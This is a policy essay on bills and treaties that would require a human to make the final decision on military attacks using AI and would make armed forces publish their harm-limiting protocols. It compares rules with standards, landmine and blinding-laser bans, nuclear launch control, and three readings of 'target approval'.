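# Requiring a Human Decision to Attack and Publishing Protocols for Military AI

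## How attacks are decided and where AI enters

Militaries use artificial intelligence to search sensor data for targets, recommend which targets to strike and, in some weapons, carry out the strike. Two policy commitments would limit this use and make it more transparent. The first requires a human to make the final decision on when and what to attack. The second requires armed forces to publish their protocols for limiting harm from military AI, so that outsiders can compare their conduct with the rules.

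Several bills in Congress would require a human decision to attack. In July 2026, US Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan bill to ensure that humans make the final decision when the US military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban the Department of Defense from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, according to her office (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a designated human commander ultimate authority over any use of force with AI-enabled autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons, MeriTalk reported.

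The second commitment has fewer backers, and they tend to ask for only parts of it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the Pentagon to consider publishing rules for using weapons with autonomous functions in combat, and drafted seven in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). The campaign group Human Rights Watch comes closest to proposing both commitments. Its briefing for UN talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), asked states to keep "meaningful human control" over military AI, to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force, and to set out in their own doctrine how they will keep protecting civilians.

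### The targeting cycle

A commander usually reaches the decision to attack through a sequence of steps that soldiers call the kill chain. The 2018 edition of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-60*, lists six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the enemy keeps a truck-mounted missile launcher in a barn at the edge of a village.

In the *find* step, a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle leaving the barn. So far it is only an "emerging target", a detection worth a second look. Staff may pursue it at once, hand it to planners for a later attack, keep watching or drop it. If it turns out to be something protected, they can enter it on the no-strike list. To *fix* the truck, they turn more sensors on it until they have positively identified it, located it precisely enough for a weapon and estimated how long it will stay exposed. Then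 they *track* it. If it drives under trees and the sensors lose it, staff have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

The decision to attack comes in the step the doctrine calls *target*. Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force). They estimate the damage to the village, pick a weapon, clear the airspace and present an option to whoever has the authority to approve it. In *engage*, a controller sends the order to an aircraft and its crew fires. The crew and controllers keep checking the identification during the engagement in case something has changed. In *assess*, analysts judge whether the weapon hit and whether to recommend another strike. Approval and firing are therefore separate acts, often by different people, so a rule about "the final decision" has to specify which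 act it covers.

The launcher appeared suddenly, but the Joint Chiefs want most targets to come from *deliberate targeting*, the procedure for planned attacks. For a bridge or a command bunker, planners study the target, choose a weapon, estimate the civilian harm and add the target to a list, which the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends. They may schedule the attack for a set hour or hold it on call, with the target chosen but the time still open. If the expected harm to civilians exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Forces still follow the six steps for a planned target, but mostly to confirm an earlier decision.

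The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* describes *dynamic targeting* as the procedure for targets that staff identify too late, or do not select in time, to include in the plan. It usually takes place within the current 24 hours of operations and can be much faster. When the aircraft that spots a launcher can also shoot at it, finding and fixing the target almost merge into one step, and the Joint Chiefs foresee "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". To allow this, the commander decides as much as possible beforehand: what counts as an urgent target, how much risk to civilians is acceptable, and which subordinate may approve an attack. So even in a sudden attack, people make some of the judgements before anyone sees the target.

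### What AI does at each step

In the find step, image-recognition software scans drone video and satellite pictures for objects that resemble a launcher. In early tests of Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform, the software identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). The software has had years to improve since then. The drop in accuracy in snow matters more than the average because it illustrates a general weakness of AI systems in conditions unlike their training data.

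In the fix and track steps, software merges many feeds into one picture. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes how Ukraine's Delta system takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic detectors and civilians reporting through a chatbot. In the target step, software ranks targets and proposes weapons and courses of action. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that planners now also ask it to choose the means of attack and build the kill chains. In the engage step, software inside a munition can recognise the launcher and steer towards it. Assessment again consists largely of reading images, so the tools used in the find step help there too.

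The main attraction of AI is speed. British forces tested Project ASGARD, a digital targeting system, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, and its backers presented it as a way to cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes, Human Rights Watch noted. Another argument for AI is that it could help militaries analyze more of the information they collect. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) that his command often left a lot of information unused because it had too few analysts.

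Most of these tools are *decision-support systems*, software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or courses of action for a human to act on. An *autonomous weapon system* is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If Maven marks the truck as a launcher, the truck is not attacked unless someone acts on that output, whereas an autonomous drone that classifies the truck as a launcher attacks it without waiting for an operator.

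In practice, the boundary can shift. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that its operators came to use it for targeting by experimenting with it. A legal review of the first use would not have covered the second. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not extend to decision-support systems, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. CSIS argues that the directive's definition depends on what the human does, so it should cover any software that selects targets and directs weapons at them without an operator, whether or not the software is inside a munition. These positions are more compatible than they first appear, because decision-support software would become part of an autonomous weapon if it no longer waited for a person.

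Public debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons. In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey (2026) objects that AI companies' "red lines" against fully autonomous weapons draw attention away from the decision-support tools those companies are helping to build today. The objection is also relevant to the first commitment, because a rule that covered only autonomous weapons would not affect most present uses of AI in targeting.

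### Weapons that have long selected their own targets

Autonomy in weapons is much older than current AI. CNAS traces autonomy in American weapons to the Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that entered combat in May 1943. It detected German submarines with underwater microphones and homed in on the sound. Nobody could direct it once it was in the water, but a person had already chosen the submarine, so the Pentagon classifies such "fire-and-forget" weapons as *semi-autonomous*.

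The semi-autonomous category is broad. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each can select and hit an armoured vehicle by itself within an area of about 1,500 by 500 feet. The bomb still counts as semi-autonomous because a human chose the group.

The CAPTOR mine of 1979 was fully autonomous. Once crews had anchored it in deep water and activated it, its sonar monitored passing submarines, and it could release a torpedo at a hostile one without further human action. CNAS rates the risk of a mistaken attack as extremely low because there were no civilian objects at that depth, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

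The same approach looked more dangerous on land. The Pentagon developed a small flying munition, LOCAAS, to hunt for mobile missile launchers across 62 square miles. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search covered a larger area or lasted longer.

Militaries have accepted the most autonomy in missile defence, because a large raid can overwhelm human operators. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, both in service since the 1980s, have automatic modes in which the system selects and engages incoming aircraft or missiles while operators watch. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that the Navy fits to ships as a last defence at close range, can also search, track and fire by itself.

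People usually describe the human's role in relation to "the loop", a general name for a decision-making process (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). A human *in the loop* must approve each engagement. A human *on the loop* can watch the weapon and stop it. When the human is *out of the loop*, nobody approves engagements or supervises the weapon once it is active. A missile battery that waits for an officer's consent before each launch has a human in the loop, Patriot in automatic mode has one on the loop, and CAPTOR had neither.

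The terms describe how a crew operates a weapon more than what the weapon is. Patriot's crew can take back control quickly, and has good reason to when friendly aircraft are nearby. Humans still make decisions when they are "out of the loop"; someone chose to lay the mine, and where. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which has worked on the subject with the Red Cross, is concerned that autonomy puts more distance "in time, space and understanding" between human decisions to use force and their consequences (SIPRI, 2020).

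### Three duties under the law of war

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to an attack whatever technology the attacker uses. *Distinction* is the duty to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. *Precautions in attack* are the steps an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to "do everything feasible to verify" that a target is not civilian. *AI in Weapons Systems* (Breeze, 2023) describes this duty as customary law, which generally binds even states that never ratified the treaty, such as the United States.

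Distinction means making sure that the truck is a launcher and not a milk tanker. Under proportionality, the commander weighs the military benefit of destroying one launcher against the likely deaths in the houses next to the barn. Precautions might mean waiting until the truck reaches open road, or using a smaller bomb.

Software can help with the first of these tasks more readily than with the second. US staff produce a repeatable numerical estimate of casualties, but under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine the decision to strike may not rest solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process". Assaad and Dorsey stress that commanders remain answerable for verifying targets and weighing civilian harm, whatever system they use. Lawyers disagree about whether the three duties by themselves require a human to make the judgements, which is one reason to seek a separate commitment to settle the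 point.

### Who can make the commitment

A head of government can impose either commitment by order, and a successor can withdraw it just as easily. Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that on June 5, 2026 President Trump directed the Pentagon to remove "unnecessary barriers" to the rapid deployment of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A defence ministry can bind its own forces, as the Pentagon did with that directive in 2012, but it can later rewrite the rule. A legislature's commitment is harder to undo. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment to the annual defence act would write the 2023 version of the directive into law, so changing it would take another act of Congress.

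States can also make joint commitments. By late 2023, 47 states had endorsed a US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding, according to Vergun in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. A supplier can set terms for its own product. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, declined to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). Such terms do not cover other suppliers' products, and the customer can switch suppliers. A supplier has little control over whether the protocols are published, because the ministry holds them, but a legislature can order the ministry to release them.

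The question became pressing in 2026 because the US military was by then using AI in combat on a large scale, first in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in the war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said under oath that AI helped US forces in that war send over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The Pentagon had meanwhile fallen out with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. By July, members of both houses of Congress had proposed competing bills, and the yearly defence act was the most likely way to pass any of them.

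## What makes a commitment a bright line

The proposals before Congress differ in how much they leave to the judgement of the people they would bind. Senator Slotkin's bill would stop the Pentagon from firing an autonomous weapon to kill unless a human has authorized it. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence act would require the Pentagon to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 already contains that phrase, which has lacked a clear definition, as Liang noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Legal scholars would call Slotkin's ban a rule and the committee's wording a standard.

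### Rules and standards

The Harvard legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ in when somebody gives the law its content. Lawmakers settle what a rule means before anyone acts, whereas a court or an investigator settles what a standard means afterwards, when judging a particular act. In Kaplow's example, if the law bans driving faster than 55 miles per hour, a court needs to know only the speed. If the law bans driving at an "excessive" speed, the court must also decide how fast was too fast on that road on that day.

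A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because its drafters have to think through the cases in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because everyone who uses it has to do some of that thinking again. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often, since with enough uses a rule saves more work than it took to write. Attacks recur very often in a modern air campaign. Early in the war with Iran, US forces struck a target about every three minutes.

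People also find it easier to obey a law when it's clear what the law requires. A drone operator can check whether an officer has approved a target, but she can't know whether a board of inquiry will decide years later that the level of human judgement was appropriate.

A rule's drawback is that it fits some cases badly. A requirement that an officer approve every target would stop a ship's gun from shooting down a missile by itself over empty sea, where a mistake would hurt nobody. It would also permit an attack that an officer approved without looking at the evidence. Kaplow attributes bad fit to a rule's simplicity rather than to fixing its content in advance. A speed limit can vary with the weather, and a rule on attacks can exempt missile defence. But each refinement makes the rule harder to learn and to apply under fire. Military AI also changes so fast that drafters will fail to foresee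 some cases, so a standard will stay suitable for longer than a rule.

Standards are also easier to stretch, because the armed forces hold most of the facts and choose which to release. These facts include how long the operator had, how well the software had performed and what else the commander could have done. If a commander claims that the pace of battle left only a few seconds for human judgement, and that a few seconds were therefore appropriate, an outsider will struggle to refute it.

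The law of war contains both rules and standards. Proportionality is a standard, since nobody has found a number that determines when civilian harm is "excessive". Treaty bans on particular weapons are closer to rules.

### Testing three sentences

A *bright-line commitment* is a rule whose breach anyone can recognise from plain facts, without weighing the circumstances of the case. To work in practice, the rule needs exact wording and a list of exceptions set beforehand, or the people it binds will find new ones when they need them. Someone other than the actor must be able to check compliance, and departing from the rule must have a consequence, whether a penalty, lost funding or only the embarrassment of announcing it.

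The agreement on military AI that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on November 20, 2026, is an example of a vague commitment. He told CNBC that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. The first statement covers every military decision made by AI, but the other two cover only major actions or operations. Neither "major" nor "involved" is defined, so an operator who switches on a swarm of drones and walks away could arguably count as involved. Neither government has explained how the agreement will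 work, as Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It has no listed exceptions, no inspector and no stated consequence for a breach.

The Pentagon's wording does somewhat better. Directive 3000.09 requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this is an order about design, officials inside the department can review a weapon and delay it if it falls short. But plain facts still don't establish a breach, since two honest reviewers could examine the same weapon and disagree. The sentence has no exceptions and needs none, because "appropriate" can be interpreted to fit whatever the weapon allows. A design that leaves room for judgement also doesn't guarantee that anyone uses it in a particular attack.

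A drafter who wanted a bright line might write something like this:

> No one may release a weapon against a target unless a named officer has approved an attack on that target within the past hour and the approval is in the log. The only exception is defence against incoming missiles, rockets and shells. The inspector general reads the logs every quarter and reports each breach to Congress, and the program responsible loses its funding until Congress restores it.

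Exact wording makes this commitment possible to check, because the log either contains a name and a time or it doesn't. But exact wording doesn't make a commitment wise, and this one would be a nuisance. If the missile launcher from the village drove under trees and came out again 61 minutes after the approval, the crew would have to ask again, even if they were certain it was the same truck. An officer could also satisfy the rule by approving everything the software proposed. "Target" still needs a definition, since it could mean one truck or a whole column.

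### Who can undo it, and how fast

A commitment's durability depends a good deal on whether it appears in a speech, a directive, a contract, a statute or a treaty, even when the wording is the same.

| Form | Who can undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or joint statement | The leader who made it, or a successor | At once |
| Directive | The head of the department, or the president | Days to months |
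| Supplier contract | The two parties together, or either one by walking away on the contract's terms | Weeks to months |
| Statute | Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses without it | Usually months, with a regular opening in the yearly defence act |
| Treaty | Any member, for itself, by giving notice | Six months for the landmine ban, a year for the blinding-laser ban |

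Treaties are the most formal commitments, but they are not always the hardest to leave. A government can withdraw from a treaty on its own if its constitution allows, whereas a US president who wants to change a statute has to persuade Congress. Contract terms can come under pressure within weeks. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and by February the department was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits, Liang reported.

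Putting a commitment in a durable form, such as a statute, doesn't make up for weak wording. Congress, for example, has passed a statute that only expresses an opinion on AI and nuclear weapons.

### How waivers turn a rule back into a standard

A *waiver* is a formal decision to exempt a system or an operation from a requirement. Officials grant a waiver in response to a specific case, typically because the military need is urgent, whereas drafters write an exception before they know which cases will arise.

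Suppose a rule forbids attacking any target that no officer has approved, but lets a commander waive the rule when the need is urgent. The launcher outside the village may drive off in ten minutes. So might most targets that staff discover during the day's operations, and the commander could call nearly all of them urgent. An investigator could have checked the log to see whether an officer approved the target, but now has to judge whether the need was urgent enough. The waiver turns the rule into a standard, applied by the commander who wants the attack to go ahead.

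Waivers weaken a commitment less when they are documented. If only a minister can grant a waiver, in writing and for a fixed period, and must send a copy to the legislature, outsiders can count the waivers, and an attack with neither an approval nor a waiver is clearly a breach. Directive 3000.09 allows a waiver of its senior review for urgent military need. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous-weapons waivers among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

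### Human control of nuclear launch

The great powers have come closer to a shared line on nuclear launch than on any other part of military AI. In February 2023, the US State Department issued the first version of its political declaration on military AI, which asked states to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024) summary. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House (2024) transcript.

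In July 2024, Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues proposed an amendment, printed in the Congressional Record (2024), that would have made it US policy to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Congress passed a weaker provision that December. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions.

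Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described this as the policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on, but their statement in Lima covered the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the principle in the statute covers carrying out that decision. Markey's amendment also covered the information that reaches the president, which may be where AI matters most. If warning software mistook a satellite reading for an incoming attack, the president might order a launch within minutes and officers might turn their keys. Because a human made the decision and humans carried it out, the launch would violate neither the Lima statement nor the statute's principle, read literally. Markey's wording would give much stronger grounds for objecting.

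Section 1638 is also a statement of policy. It uses "should", sets no penalty and requires no reports, so although it is a statute, it has little more force than a speech. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further and flatly prohibit using AI for a decision to launch. The leaders had a chance to put the idea in a joint text on November 19, 2026, when Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin approved a four-point declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they did not mention AI.

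Nobody has publicly shown that either government has handed a launch decision to software. This is weak evidence that they are keeping the commitment, because an outsider would have almost no way to detect a breach. A better reason for confidence is that leaders lose very little by keeping it, since few would want to give up that decision to a machine or to anyone else. Militaries have the opposite incentive in conventional targeting, where they buy AI largely for speed and human approval takes time. The nuclear case is therefore little guide to whether they would keep a similar promise that put them at a disadvantage.

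### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, delegates at a UN conference in Vienna adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons, adding it to a 1980 convention on conventional arms. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if that is only one of the weapon's functions in combat. It defines blindness by an eye-chart score, as vision worse than 20/200 measured with both eyes. Armies may still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment, and the protocol explicitly exempts blindness that results incidentally from such use.

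More than 100 states have joined the protocol banning blinding laser weapons, and no army openly fields one as a regular weapon. But the protocol does poorly on two of the tests, because it has no inspectors and sets no penalty. Its wording is also weak. Whether a laser is "specifically designed" to blind depends on what its designers intended, and a laser that dazzles at one distance may blind at another.

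Timing probably explains much of the success of the ban on blinding lasers. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was already marketing a portable laser for use against eyes, but no army had built its plans around such weapons. Governments gave up a weapon they barely had while keeping the lasers they valued. The ban's effect is hard to separate from lack of interest, since armies have many other ways to stop an enemy soldier.

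For military AI, this suggests that a bright line is easier to hold if governments draw it before they depend on what it forbids. They already depend on software that recommends targets, but may not yet depend on weapons that hunt individual people without an operator, which is an argument for settling the wording on those weapons soon.

### Anti-personnel mines

The landmine ban is a harder test, because armies had relied on these mines for decades. On December 3 and 4, 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Amnesty International (2025) noted that the treaty bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and that it had 164 member states in April 2025.

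The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as a mine designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A charge that a soldier sets off by remote command while watching the ground falls outside the ban. The treaty therefore already separates weapons that an operator sets off from weapons that the victim sets off, based on a physical fact about the trigger, without reference to "appropriate" judgement.

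By the tests above, the Mine Ban Treaty is about as bright a line as any in an arms treaty. Members can't attach reservations, though the text lets them keep a few mines for training. They report on their stocks every year, and deminers and journalists can find mines in the ground. A member that wants to leave must give public notice and wait six months.

Five members left the Ottawa Convention anyway. On March 18, 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their plan to withdraw, arguing that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, Baltic Sentinel reported. Finland gave notice on July 10, citing its defence needs in a worse security environment, according to its Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025). The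 three Baltic states ceased to be bound on December 27, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity. Finland followed on January 10, 2026, and Poland on February 20. All five border Russia, which never joined, so their withdrawals also bear on the objection that rivals will not be bound.

The withdrawals show that exact wording and a respected treaty will not restrain a government that comes to believe its survival is at stake. They also show that a bright line can still make a government change course openly. The five announced the change, gave reasons and stayed bound until the notice ran out, which gave other governments and their own citizens months to object. None claimed that some new mine fell outside the definition, or that laying mines was "appropriate" in the circumstances. If the treaty had set a standard instead of a bright line, they could have changed their practice without telling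 anyone.

Casualty figures are a poor measure of whether the landmine ban works. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. But Myanmar's civil war and Syria drove the increase, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), and Myanmar is not a member of the Ottawa Convention. The Finnish foreign ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says only that leaving would let Finland start planning to reintroduce mines. Clearance also continued, and MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) counts 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed in 2025.

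Ukraine has not withdrawn, but it declared its obligations "suspended" until the war ends. Global Rift reported objections from Canada, the UN and lawyers, who find no right of suspension in the text. Ordinary withdrawal would not have helped, because a member that is in an armed conflict when its six-month withdrawal period ends stays bound until the conflict is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from dropping the ban when it mattered most. But the clause also gives a threatened state a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as Russia's other neighbours did. Anyone drafting a rule on human decisions to attack will face the same choice. The promise means little if countries can easily withdraw during a war, but preventing them from doing so may persuade the most exposed countries to leave early or never join.

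## What counts as the final decision on when and what to attack

In the plainest sense, the final decision to attack is the last human choice without which a particular attack would not take place. Nearly every attack depends on such a choice, even if someone made it weeks earlier, as might happen with a CAPTOR mine. DiNapoli noted that James Baker, a former judge who writes about AI and national security, argued that a human is "always in the loop in some manner", because a human writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. If that were enough, a rule requiring a human to make the final decision would forbid almost nothing. To be useful, the rule has to specify what the human must have decided.

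### The parts of an attack decision

An attack on the missile launcher outside the village involves at least five choices: which target to hit, when, where, with what weapon, and how much expected harm to civilians to accept. One officer can make all five, but they are usually divided among people and software. A commander might approve the launcher as the target and set a limit on civilian harm, while her staff picks a bomb, the aircrew decides when to drop it, and the bomb's seeker determines the point of impact.

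The commitment covers only when and what to attack, but the expected harm also depends on other choices, such as the place and the weapon. Attacking the launcher might endanger nobody on an empty road at night but a dozen people beside a market at noon. An officer who approves the attack without specifying a time or place hasn't decided how many civilians to put at risk. To make the final decision in practice, a human has to set the target or a description of it, a time window, an area if the target can move, and a limit on civilian harm. Software could still choose the weapon if every weapon available to it would keep the harm within that limit.

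US policy doesn't require a human to decide all of this. The glossary of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets" for engagement, and doesn't mention time, place or harm. A semi-autonomous weapon may control the "timing of when to fire" as long as an operator keeps control over which targets it engages. Senator Schiff's HALO Act, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would narrow this slightly, because its matching item covers only "input on timing". Requiring an officer to set a time window would be simpler. An officer who allows ten minutes leaves software very little to decide, compared with one who lets it pick the day.

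The person who makes the final decision may also know less than someone earlier in the chain. If a commander approves a strike on a truck at 10:00 and a pilot fires at 10:07, the pilot makes the final decision, because she could still have refused. But she may have seen neither the casualty estimate nor the evidence that the truck is a launcher. She can only check the conditions that the commander passed on, such as "this truck, on this stretch of road, before 10:30, with nobody else nearby". If software releases the weapon instead of a pilot, the commander's approval becomes the final decision, and the software has to check those conditions.

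### Three readings of the commitment

People who agree that a human should make the final decision can still disagree about the *unit of approval*, meaning what a human approves in one decision. It could be a single target, a named group of targets, a class of targets within set limits, or the use of a weapon system. This leads to three readings of the commitment.

Under *target approval*, a weapon may attack a target only if a human has identified that target, or a particular group that includes it, and approved the attack within a stated period, such as the past hour. Software may find and recommend the target, guide the weapon and choose the exact moment of impact. Target approval forbids weapons that search for their own targets, and crews may not rely on an expired approval.

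*Bounded approval* requires a human to approve an attack with four limits: a class of targets, an area, a time window and a maximum number of engagements. Within those limits, the weapon may select targets by itself. An officer might authorize up to five attacks on mobile missile launchers in a marked valley between 2 and 4 a.m., even though no one has seen a launcher there. The approval wouldn't cover a sixth attack, a fuel truck, or a launcher in the next valley.

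Without a limit on the number of engagements, an officer can't estimate the harm she is accepting, because the expected number of mistakes grows with each attack. If a weapon makes *n* attacks and each has a probability *p* of hitting the wrong thing, the expected number of mistaken attacks is *n* × *p*. If the software is wrong once in 20 attacks, for example, the expected number is 0.25 for five attacks and 5 for 100 attacks.

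*Deployment approval* requires only that a human decide to deploy the system. The weapon may then search for any target it can recognize, for as long as it keeps working. This reading forbids only a system that goes into action without a human order. But if the "system" is the software that commands many munitions, as CSIS proposes, one decision to switch it on could cover every drone it later launches.

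Deployment approval is hard to reconcile with the wording of the commitment. Someone who activates a weapon for a month against any tank it finds has decided neither when nor what to attack. Target approval fits the wording best. Bounded approval could come close to target approval if it covers one field for one hour, or to deployment approval if it covers a whole front for a whole summer. A rule that uses bounded approval as a bright line therefore has to specify a maximum area and duration, or commanders can widen the limits until they no longer restrict anything.

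Schiff's bill is closest to bounded approval. Under the U.S. Senate text, the Pentagon would have to design each system to complete engagements within a designated time frame, area and set of potential targets. If the system couldn't stay within those limits, it would have to stop until people had evaluated the problem. A commander would also have to review any attack on targets outside the authorization and any step that "materially" expanded the targets or the area. But the bill sets no maximum number of engagements, and "materially" calls for judgement. It also lets the Pentagon name one accountable commander for a whole "class of engagements", so it doesn't require a separate decision on each target.

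The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft doesn't specify how much a single approval can cover. According to Liang, it would require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", with supervision and a way to intervene or end the operation. A commander could arguably comply by activating a weapon for a week and staying ready to shut it off.

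The Pentagon's procedures may be moving away from human approval of targets, though outsiders can't confirm it. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the department approved a new targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. Under the existing procedures a human starts each action, whereas the new doctrine would let AI start some steps under human supervision. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Both accounts could be true, because AI could start the work on a target and a human could still approve the attack. Without the text, we can't tell whether that approval would cover one target or many.

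### A particular target and a type of target

Target approval depends on distinguishing a particular target from a type of target. For groups, the Department of Defense uses the term *specific target group*, which means a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, flight of aircraft or flotilla of ships. The term excludes general classes, such as a model of tank. Schiff's bill uses nearly the same definition.

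When an operator approves an attack on a formation she can see, she decides which tanks are in the group. She can count them and check whether they are parked next to a school. If she instead approves attacks on a model of tank, the weapon's software decides later, object by object, what counts as that model. Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so even software that recognized it perfectly could attack friendly tanks. It might also attack one in a museum, or one whose crew had climbed out to surrender.

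Specifying a type of target, an area and a time window is not the same as choosing a particular target, but the difference can be very small. If live video shows four tanks in a field and nothing else, "any tank in this field for the next five minutes" describes the same four tanks that an operator would have named. If nobody has looked at the field, an operator who gives that instruction is guessing what the weapon will find there.

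Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests the definition with an example in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If their attacks violated the law of war, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible.

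A rule could settle this case by requiring sensors to follow each tank without interruption from the formation to its hiding place. The tanks would then still be the ones the commander approved. If the sensors lost them, the drones would be looking for "tanks near here", which is a type of target and would need a new approval. This condition would be strict, since smoke and trees often interrupt tracking, but investigators could check it against sensor records.

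Homing weapons complicate the distinction because some of them find the target only after launch. A missile may fly towards a ship beyond the horizon and switch on its seeker near the end. The Department of Defense still counts it as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will detect only the targets that an operator selected. Whether the missile hits the chosen ship depends partly on which other ships are in view. It is more likely to do so after a short flight over an empty stretch of sea than in a busy shipping lane, but its classification is the same in both cases.

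### The readings applied to hard cases

The table applies each reading to the same cases. "Yes" means the attack would comply with that reading, but it could still violate the law of war.

| Case | Target approval | Bounded approval | Deployment approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-seeking missile launched at an aircraft the pilot chose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ship defence in automatic mode | No, without an exemption for incoming weapons | Yes, with a set threat type, zone and period; the maximum can equal the ammunition on board | Yes |
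| Loitering munition searching for radars | No, because nobody has picked the radar | Yes, with all four limits | Yes |
| Drone that loses its link after a human picked the target | Yes, if it attacks only that target before the approval expires | Yes, within the limits; it may switch targets only if the approval covers a class | Yes, even if it picks a new target |
| Swarm sent into a marked area | No, unless a human approves each target or specific group the drones find | Only with a target class, a time window and a maximum as well as the area | Yes |
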